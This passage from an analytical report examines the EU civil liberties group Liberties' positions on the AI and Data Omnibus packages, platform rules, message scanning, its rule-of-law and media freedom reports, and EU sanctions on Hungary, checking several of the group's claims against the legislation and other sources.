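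Liberties described these changes inaccurately. Naranjo and Day wrote that providers of high-risk systems would disclose less in the database, but the reduced disclosure applies to systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk category. In June Naranjo wrote that "all AI systems" classified as not high-risk must be registered. The duty covers only systems in the listed high-risk areas that their providers have exempted, and has never applied to spam filters or video games.

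#### Documentation and rights assessments

Naranjo also said that simplified technical documentation would leave the public with less information. This documentation is for authorities and the bodies that check whether a system complies, and the Act never required companies to publish it. Small firms could already use a simplified form. The Omnibus extends the option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. The Commission has yet to write the template for this form, and one that leaves out too much could still weaken supervision.

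If a deployer has already covered a point in its data protection assessment, the new text allows it to refer to that passage or copy it into the FRIA. Naranjo wrote that the text "requires" these cross-references, but they are optional. His worry is still reasonable. A data protection assessment of a welfare system may focus on how an office stores and shares records, and say little about whether the system wrongly stops people's benefits. A busy office could copy in the material on records and neglect the harm to claimants. Much will depend on the questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office has to produce. Liberties had asked for civil society to help write it, but the amended article gives no such role. Lawmakers kept the duty to notify an authority of the FRIA's result, although industry groups had wanted to remove it.

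#### Sensitive data and machinery

Checking a system for bias often requires sensitive data. For example, an employer cannot easily tell whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants of one ethnic origin without knowing the applicants' ethnic origin. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems and models. They may use the data only where strictly necessary and where synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must also secure it, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards.

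This is better described as a conflict between two rights than as a loss, the label Naranjo and Day gave it, because the people whose data a company collects may belong to the groups that the check is meant to protect. The risk is that many organisations can now claim the exception, while the authorities that would have to oversee them are short of staff.

AI used as a safety component in industrial machines now falls mainly under the EU's machinery law. Naranjo called this a loophole that German industry had demanded. But the Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that give a consistent level of protection. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the new date for AI in other regulated products. If the Commission adds them in full and on time, the change may reduce protection only a little.

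The Omnibus also softens the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support "AI literacy" among their employees but need not guarantee any particular level.

### New bans and stronger central enforcement

The AI Omnibus also added two prohibitions to the Act, which neither of Liberties' summaries mentions. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, including nudifier apps. The other covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

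A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A user breaks the ban only by setting out to make the material. Michael McNamara, a liberal Irish MEP who led the negotiations for the Parliament's civil liberties committee, called the nudifier ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

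The AI Office also gained the power to directly supervise AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect and fine companies. Liberties had asked for better enforcement rather than new rules, so this part of the law is close to what it wanted, provided that the AI Office gets the staff it needs. Liberties left out both changes, which made the Omnibus look more one-sided than it is. Liberties' main complaint still holds, because neither change replaces the postponed safeguards for policing, welfare or hiring.

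### The Data Omnibus

Liberties' objections to the Data Omnibus concern rights that people can already use. Naranjo and Day set out five:

- **Personal data.** The GDPR protects only data that counts as personal. Liberties feared that a vaguer definition would let companies take more information out of its protection.
- **AI training.** A company can process data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The proposal would make this easier to claim for AI, and Liberties warned that private photographs and chat histories could be used.
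- **Access.** People would find it harder to obtain the data that companies hold about them.
- **Automated decisions.** Companies and authorities could leave more decisions to software, for example on job applications.
- **Cookies.** Liberties wanted browsers to send a signal refusing tracking, which websites would have to respect.

Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Turki reported on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

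In May, Naranjo and Day expected the Council to defend the core of the GDPR and saw the Parliament as the greater danger. The Council's position, agreed on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), partly matched that expectation. It kept the existing definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but it also supported wider use of personal data for AI. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) described the position as making data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection.

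The sharpest criticism came from noyb, which argued in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would presume that companies have an overriding interest when they process personal data "in the context of AI". This could include decades-old posts and data about people who never used the company's service. The Council pointed to the right to object, but noyb replied that people already have this right. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, said in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) that the text maintained "high standards for data privacy". Keeping the old definition protects people against one of the changes Liberties feared, but this is less reassuring if companies can use the data for AI without justifying each use.

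The Data Omnibus is not yet law. In October, noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs had tabled. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text.

### Platforms, elections and deepfakes

Liberties takes a similar position on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms handle content. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including those to elections. In its March 2026 submission, Liberties asked the Commission not to reopen the law, because enforcement had barely begun and the Commission was still hiring core staff. It also urged the EU not to hold back enforcement to please the United States government. Waiting for evidence before rewriting a new law is sensible, but the same reasoning is also grounds for postponing changes that Liberties might want, such as stricter duties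 for platforms.

An EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Advertisers must label political advertisements and disclose who paid for them. They need people's explicit consent to target them online using personal data, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or ethnic origin. Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, stopped selling political advertisements in the EU when the rules took effect. Liberties monitored election advertising in six countries in 2024, and has also studied paid influencers and Hungary's 2026 election. The withdrawal of Google and Meta makes such research harder in one respect, because ordinary posts do not appear in the platforms' advertising archives.

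Liberties also wanted the AI Act's rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to start on time. Simon gave the example of a fabricated video, released the weekend before an election, in which a candidate admits to a crime. She argued that the damage would be irreversible by the time the law could address it.

The Act imposes two relevant duties. Companies that make AI generators must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, and those who use AI to create a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Omnibus delayed only the first duty, and only for generators on the market before 2 August 2026, which had until 2 December to comply. Hungary's April 2026 election took place before either duty would have applied, even under the original timetable.

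Simon's example also shows the limits of labels, since someone who fabricates a confession to swing an election is unlikely to label it honestly. Machine-readable marks could help platforms find such a video, but only if the forger used a tool that adds them and did not remove them.

### Scanning private messages

Liberties also opposes scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material, a practice critics call "chat control". In 2022, the Commission proposed a permanent law that would have allowed authorities to order scanning, even on services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message.

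The case for scanning is that many child victims are too young or too frightened to report abuse, and a message service may be the first to find the evidence. Victims are also harmed again each time someone shares an old image. The argument is strongest for known images, because software can compare a file's digital fingerprint with a list that investigators have already checked. It is weaker for new images and for grooming (when an adult wins a child's trust online in order to abuse them), because the software has to guess in those cases.

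Opponents object that scanning everyone's messages would search millions of people whom nobody suspects. Even a low error rate could flag many innocent family photographs. On an encrypted service, the software would have to inspect messages on the user's phone, and a government could later ask for it to look for other things. These objections support limiting detection to particular suspects with a judge's approval, which is close to what the Parliament wants, but they do not show that all detection is wrong.

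Companies needed an exception from EU privacy law to scan messages voluntarily, and the earlier one expired in April 2026. The Council wanted to let them resume scanning to protect minors while talks on the permanent law continued, according to Telecompaper's *EU council seeks to reinstate interim measures against online child sexual abuse*. In July the EU restored the exception until 3 April 2028. Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026) named Outlook, Gmail and Instagram among the services that could use it. The exception does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages.

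The permanent law is harder to agree on. In June, the Council wanted to let services scan all users voluntarily, while the Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects. Meister (2026) described this as the central dispute in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a sixth trilogue at the end of September brought no agreement on private chats.

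By late November the negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. If the exclusion holds, opponents will have defeated the most intrusive part of the 2022 proposal. The negotiators had not yet decided whether companies may look for new material and grooming, or whether scanning needs a specific target and a judge's approval. The next trilogue is due on 8 December 2026.

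## How does Liberties judge the rule of law and media freedom in Europe?

Liberties publishes a yearly report on the rule of law, the principle that the law binds those in power and that independent courts can hold them to it. The seventh edition appeared on 30 March 2026 and covers 2025. About 40 groups in 22 EU countries contributed to the report, which runs to more than 800 pages. The five EU countries not included are Austria, Cyprus, Finland, Luxembourg and Portugal.

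### How Liberties makes the report

National groups write the country chapters, while Liberties coordinates them and adds the EU-wide analysis. *EU Rule of Law Erodes Further as Commission Struggles to Respond* (Toth, 2026) credits the Hungarian chapter to HCLU alone and the Dutch one to six organisations. Liberties has no Greek member, so its partner Inter Alia covered Greece.

Each chapter deals with justice, corruption, media freedom, and checks and balances. The last includes how parliaments make laws and whether people can protest or run an NGO. The European Commission uses the same four areas in its own Rule of Law Report, published every year since 2020. Since 2022 it has also made recommendations to each member state.

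The overlap is deliberate, as Liberties offers its findings to the Commission as evidence and its members meet Commission officials who visit their countries. In *Liberties’ annual Rule of Law Report on the European Union is published* (2026), the Human Rights Monitoring Institute, the Lithuanian member, calls the Liberties report the "shadow report" to the Commission's review. It is one of many sources for the Commission, which received about 280 written contributions and held more than 600 meetings for its 2026 report, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the 2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026).

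After the Commission publishes its report in July, local groups grade what their government has done about its recommendations. The Belgian chapter, which Liberties (2026) published separately, gives the Commission's grades alongside those of Belgium's League of Human Rights. The Commission saw "some further progress" on the shortage of money and staff in the courts, while the League saw none. The government had found an extra €1 billion for justice, but the League considered this too little for a system that receives 0.22% of GDP, against a European average of 0.31%.

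### Five "dismantlers" and one "hard worker"

Liberties places each country in one of four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Countries in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Hard worker | The government actively seeks meaningful improvement | Latvia |
| Stagnator | Conditions neither improve nor worsen much | Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovenia, Spain |
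| Slider | Standards fall in some areas, without a clear political strategy | Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Malta, Sweden |
| Dismantler | The government consistently and intentionally weakens the rule of law in most areas | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Italy, Slovakia |

The Czech Republic had been a hard worker the year before, and Malta a stagnator. Bulgaria and Slovakia declined in all four areas.

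*Deepening Rule of Law Crisis in the EU Exposes Shortcomings* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the worst results were in checks and balances, where the number of countries going backwards rose from nine to 13. Governments often rushed laws through parliament, and several restricted protest. Hungary banned Pride marches, and Italy's Security Decree created new offences and harsher penalties for protesters. The Commission had given no country a recommendation on the right to protest.

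Liberties assessed 100 of the recommendations the Commission made in July 2025. No government had fully carried out any of them. Liberties found no progress on 61 and backsliding on 13.

### What the 93% measures

The most quoted number from the report, 93%, is the share of the European Commission's 2025 recommendations that repeated earlier ones. Liberties' *European Commission's Rule of Law Report 2025 Gap Analysis* (2025) counts 123 recommendations, of which 114 were repeated and nine were new. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network (2026) misreported the figure, writing that 93% of earlier recommendations "remain unimplemented".

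The Commission can repeat a recommendation that a government has half carried out, so a high share of repeats does not prove that governments did nothing. The small number of new recommendations is more significant. It fell from 19 to nine in a year, and none of the nine dealt with the restrictive NGO law that Slovakia adopted in 2025.

Liberties has also published two different figures of 61%, which are easy to confuse. The March 2026 figure is based on local groups' grades and refers to no progress at all. The other, from the Gap Analysis published the previous autumn, is based on the Commission's own grades and refers to recommendations with "little or no progress" since 2022. The Gap Analysis's tables suggest that there were 92 of these out of 150, including 55 on which the Commission had seen limited or some progress.

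The law professor Laurent Pech seems to have used the older figure in *Pangloss in Brussels* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). He compared a November 2025 study, which found little or no progress on 61% of recommendations, with the Commission's claim that governments had fully or partly addressed 57%, and called the results opposite. But a recommendation with "some progress" can count towards both figures. If the study was the Gap Analysis, it also doesn't independently support Liberties.

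### How far the Commission agrees

The Commission described a "broadly positive trajectory" in its own report of 17 July 2026. It found that governments had fully or partly followed 47% of the 2025 recommendations and had made at least limited progress on another 23%. The remaining 30% saw no progress, while Liberties found no progress or backsliding on 74%.

Some of the difference comes from coverage and timing. The Commission assessed all 27 countries and could include the first half of 2026, when Hungary changed its government. But the Commission and Liberties also disagree about what counts as progress. Pech wrote that the Commission has treated draft laws and action plans as progress, whether or not they led to anything. Liberties wants to see results, and wants the Commission to add a grade for backsliding.

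A Czech case supports Liberties on this. In 2024 the Commission saw "significant progress" on conflicts of interest because the Czech Republic had passed a law, so it dropped its recommendation. The constitutional court then annulled parts of the law because of how parliament had adopted it, and the Commission had to bring the recommendation back a year later.

Outside indices also show decline, though they support the general direction of Liberties' findings better than its labels for individual countries. Pech noted that the World Justice Project's 2025 index lowered the rule of law scores of 18 of the 27 member states. He also listed seven countries where V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, saw backsliding in 2026: Croatia, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Liberties classed four of these as dismantlers but Greece, Romania and Slovenia as stagnating.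 Its fifth dismantler, Bulgaria, is not on V-Dem's list.

The European Federation of Journalists' *The EU Rule of Law report seriously underestimates the decline* (2026) also criticised the Commission, but one of its main sentences is nearly identical to one in Liberties' press release. The piece shows that Liberties has allies, but it adds little independent evidence for the criticism.

The Commission rejected the charge that governments ignore it. In *Rule of law*, a spokesperson told Botsford (2026) that the situation was serious in a few countries but that "overall engagement with the process remains strong". The Italian government did not comment when Botsford asked it to. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had earlier defended the Security Decree as protection for citizens, vulnerable people and police officers.

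### Local knowledge and its limits

Local groups can tell the Commission things that official documents leave out. In 2025 the Commission credited Hungary with "significant progress" on pay for judges and prosecutors. HCLU pointed out that the justice ministry had used the pay rise to pressure the National Judicial Council, the judges' self-governing body, into accepting court reforms. The Commission had also recommended that Slovakia introduce rules on lobbying. According to VIA IURIS, Liberties' Slovak member, the government used that advice to target NGOs rather than companies and law firms.

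The same groups also sue governments and campaign against their laws. When they write about protest rules or NGO funding, they judge measures that affect them directly. The Commission has a different weakness, since it needs governments to cooperate and lets them send factual updates before it publishes.

Liberties still classes Poland as a stagnator even though the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, which suggests that its members don't simply mark down governments they oppose. The new government has tried to restore the independence of the courts, but presidential vetoes have held it back, according to the Irish Examiner's *Five EU governments found to ‘consistently’ dismantle rule of law* (2026).

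Uneven standards between countries may be a bigger problem than political bias. Liberties classes Belgium as a slider, meaning a country that declines without a clear political strategy. But the Belgian chapter calls the weakening of courts, media and civil society "a genuine political project of ruling coalitions", which sounds much more like the definition of a dismantler. The chapter recommends only an infringement procedure by the Commission for existing breaches of EU law on judicial independence. It recommends that the EU start the preventive stage of Article 7, its procedure against countries that endanger its basic values, if Belgium undermines the rule of law, refuses to obey court decisions and abandons the European Convention on Human Rights.

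The Belgian chapter also misstates the shortage of magistrates as 43%. The heading of the press release it cites, from February 2024, calls for 43% more judges. A court system that needs 43% more judges is missing about 30% of the judges it should have.

Latvia shows the opposite pattern. Its chapter, also issued by Liberties (2026), relies partly on good scores in international rankings. It reports no progress on protecting Supreme Court appointments from political influence, a postponed lobbying register, and an attempt by parliament, vetoed by the president, to leave the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women. Latvia may still deserve the best grade of the 22, but its chapter reads more like a mixed review than praise for a reforming government. The individual findings are more informative than the four labels.

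### Judging the EU itself

The 2026 edition also examines the EU institutions. *When the Standard Bearer Starts to Slide* (McCourt, 2026), by Liberties' senior advocacy adviser, counts ten omnibus proposals in 2025, which are packages that amend several existing laws at once, like the AI Omnibus. It cites a study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency which found that lawmakers often skipped assessments of the effect on rights or did them superficially. This is the strongest part of the criticism, because the EU expects others to carry out such assessments.

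McCourt treats all ten as fast-track procedures, although an omnibus can move slowly. In its summary, Liberties goes further than McCourt and accuses "the EU institutions" of leading a campaign against watchdogs. McCourt attributes the working group on NGO funding to certain MEPs and praises the Commission's first civil society strategy. Liberties also has a direct interest here because it opposed the AI Omnibus and receives EU grants.

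### Media freedom

Liberties bases a second yearly report on the media sections of the country chapters and its own research. Liberties (2026) published the fifth *Media Freedom Report* in April, covering the same 22 countries. According to OBCT's *Liberties publishes the Media Freedom Report 2026* (2026), 43 organisations contributed to it.

Liberties' reports describe concentrated media ownership and political control of public broadcasters. Three publishers control 84% of Croatia's print market, and in the Netherlands DPG Media bought the broadcaster RTL Nederland. In Hungary the government's side received 73% of airtime on public media, and Liberties considers Slovakia's public broadcaster captured by the state. Governments can also reward friendly outlets with state advertising, as Hungary did.

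Liberties reported a record 377 serious incidents against journalists in 2025, including death threats. Attackers used explosives against investigative reporters in Italy and Greece, and 20 Italian journalists live under round-the-clock police protection. Slovenia was the main positive example, passing a media law with stricter rules on ownership, state funding and surveillance of newsrooms.

The EU has tried to address many of these problems through the European Media Freedom Act, for which Liberties campaigned. Most of the law has applied since August 2025. It requires fair and open allocation of state advertising, transparent ownership, independent public broadcasters and protection for journalists' sources. Brooks (2026), in *EU Media Freedom Worsens Amid Political Inertia to Implement New Rules*, judged the effect of this and other new rules negligible so far. That is plausible, since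 the law had applied for less than five months when the review period ended, but it is too early to call the law a failure.

Liberties also wrote that countries had failed to "transpose" the Act, which is imprecise because the Act is a regulation and applies directly. A journalist can already rely on it in a national court. Governments still have to change conflicting laws and give regulators the powers they need.

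### Spyware and abusive lawsuits

Spyware such as Pegasus gives its operator access to a phone's messages, files and microphone. In 2024 Liberties and its partners called for a ban on producing, selling or using it until adequate safeguards exist. But the Media Freedom Act lets authorities use spyware against journalists when investigating serious crime, normally with prior approval from a judge or another independent authority. Police argue that they sometimes have no other way into a criminal's encrypted phone.

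Formal approval of surveillance may not be enough, because victims cannot challenge an authorisation if nobody can establish who ordered the spying. In a recent Italian case, someone targeted the journalists Francesco Cancellato and Ciro Pellegrino with Paragon's Graphite spyware. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Liberties Report 2026* (2026), which summarises the Italian chapter, parliamentary overseers denied that Italian bodies were responsible, and court proceedings had not established the full extent of the surveillance.

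Liberties also campaigned for the EU's 2024 directive against abusive lawsuits, or SLAPPs. The directive lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded claims early and make the claimant pay the costs. It covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so a local newspaper sued by a local politician may not be protected unless national law goes further. Liberties takes part in CASE, a coalition against SLAPPs that has published a guide for governments and lawyers on applying the directive.

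Unlike the Media Freedom Act, the directive needs national laws to take effect, and these were due by 7 May 2026. In April Liberties found most countries well behind schedule. Latvia's government had approved a draft law, while Italy had not started, according to OBCT (2026). Both accounts predate the deadline, so they do not show how many countries met it.

### Foreign agent laws and emergency powers

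Foreign agent laws target groups that receive money from abroad, often with special registration, labels or investigations. Hungary's version, adopted in 2023, created a Sovereignty Protection Office with wide powers to investigate people suspected of serving foreign interests. In February 2026 Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, concluded that the law broke EU law in several ways. Wahl reports that Kokott thought the threat of an investigation and a stigmatising report could push journalists to censor themselves.

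Liberties fears that the EU is copying part of this approach. In December 2023 the Commission proposed requiring organisations that lobby for non-EU governments to register and disclose their funding. In its 2024 annual report, Liberties warned that such rules could stigmatise legitimate groups, and one of its opinion pieces argued that they would give authoritarian leaders "ammo".

The comparison has limits. The Commission wants to expose hidden influence by foreign states, and its proposal also covers commercial lobbyists. A foreign grant alone would not make an NGO's work count as lobbying for a foreign government. McCourt acknowledges that the proposal contains some safeguards for rights. The risk is greater in borderline cases. An NGO that receives a grant from a foreign government's aid agency, and then campaigns for a law that this government also favours, may struggle to show that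 it is acting on its own behalf. A hostile national authority could exploit that uncertainty.

Liberties raised a similar concern in 2020, when it and Greenpeace's EU office warned that governments were using COVID-19 emergency measures to restrict protest and criticism more than necessary. Emergency powers can last for years. Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" in 2020 and later used the war in Ukraine to justify a new one. In February 2026 the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, was still warning that these rules let the government bypass normal limits on its power.

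### Article 7 and frozen money

The EU can respond to serious breaches in two main ways. Under Article 7 of the EU Treaty, member states can suspend a country's voting rights, but only after every other government has agreed that the breach is serious and persistent. The EU can also withhold money, which is easier, and it has done so with both Hungary and Poland.

Liberties wants the Commission to do this sooner. It asks for recommendations with deadlines and measurable targets, and for a discussion of legal or financial penalties after repeated failures. It also wants different officials to handle the budget and rule-of-law compliance, so that pressure to spend does not influence decisions about compliance. It proposes that part of the withheld money go to independent media and civil society, which includes Liberties and its members.

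The European Commission has moved some way towards this. It says it made its 2026 recommendations more targeted, and wants governments to use them when planning how to spend EU funds from 2028. But its *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) rules out an automatic link between ignoring a recommendation and losing money. The Commission would also have to consider how the problem affects the use of the funds. This protects countries from losing money over failings unrelated to the funds, but leaves room for the political bargaining that Liberties wants to limit.

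Liberties published its assessment of Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary 13 days before he lost the election of 12 April 2026. By the end of May, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had announced that Hungary could receive €10 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund and €6.4 billion in regional funding if it carried out reforms. In June the member states discussed the Article 7 case against Hungary but did not close it.

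The deadlines for the recovery money put pressure on both sides. Hungary had to complete the required reforms by 31 August 2026, and the EU must make all payments by the end of the year. The law professors John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele warned that the Commission had released Poland's money too quickly after its 2023 election. They wanted the Commission to pay Hungary only once new laws were working in practice. Liberties found limited progress in Poland, which fits that warning. But a new government that gets nothing for its first reforms may find it harder to win support for the next ones.

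Hungary has since joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. In July the Commission praised the government's "intense reform efforts", but noted that high-level corruption still led to few prosecutions and final judgments.

Other reforms are harder to judge. A constitutional amendment of 13 July removed the president, an Orbán ally, and ended the terms of four constitutional judges on 1 September by restoring an age limit of 70. Supporters can argue that Hungary cannot rebuild independent institutions while Orbán's appointees control them. But Orbán also used an age limit to remove judges, and the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary over it in 2012. In its next report, Liberties will have to judge whether the new government's age limit strengthens the courts or repeats Orbán's way of removing judges.
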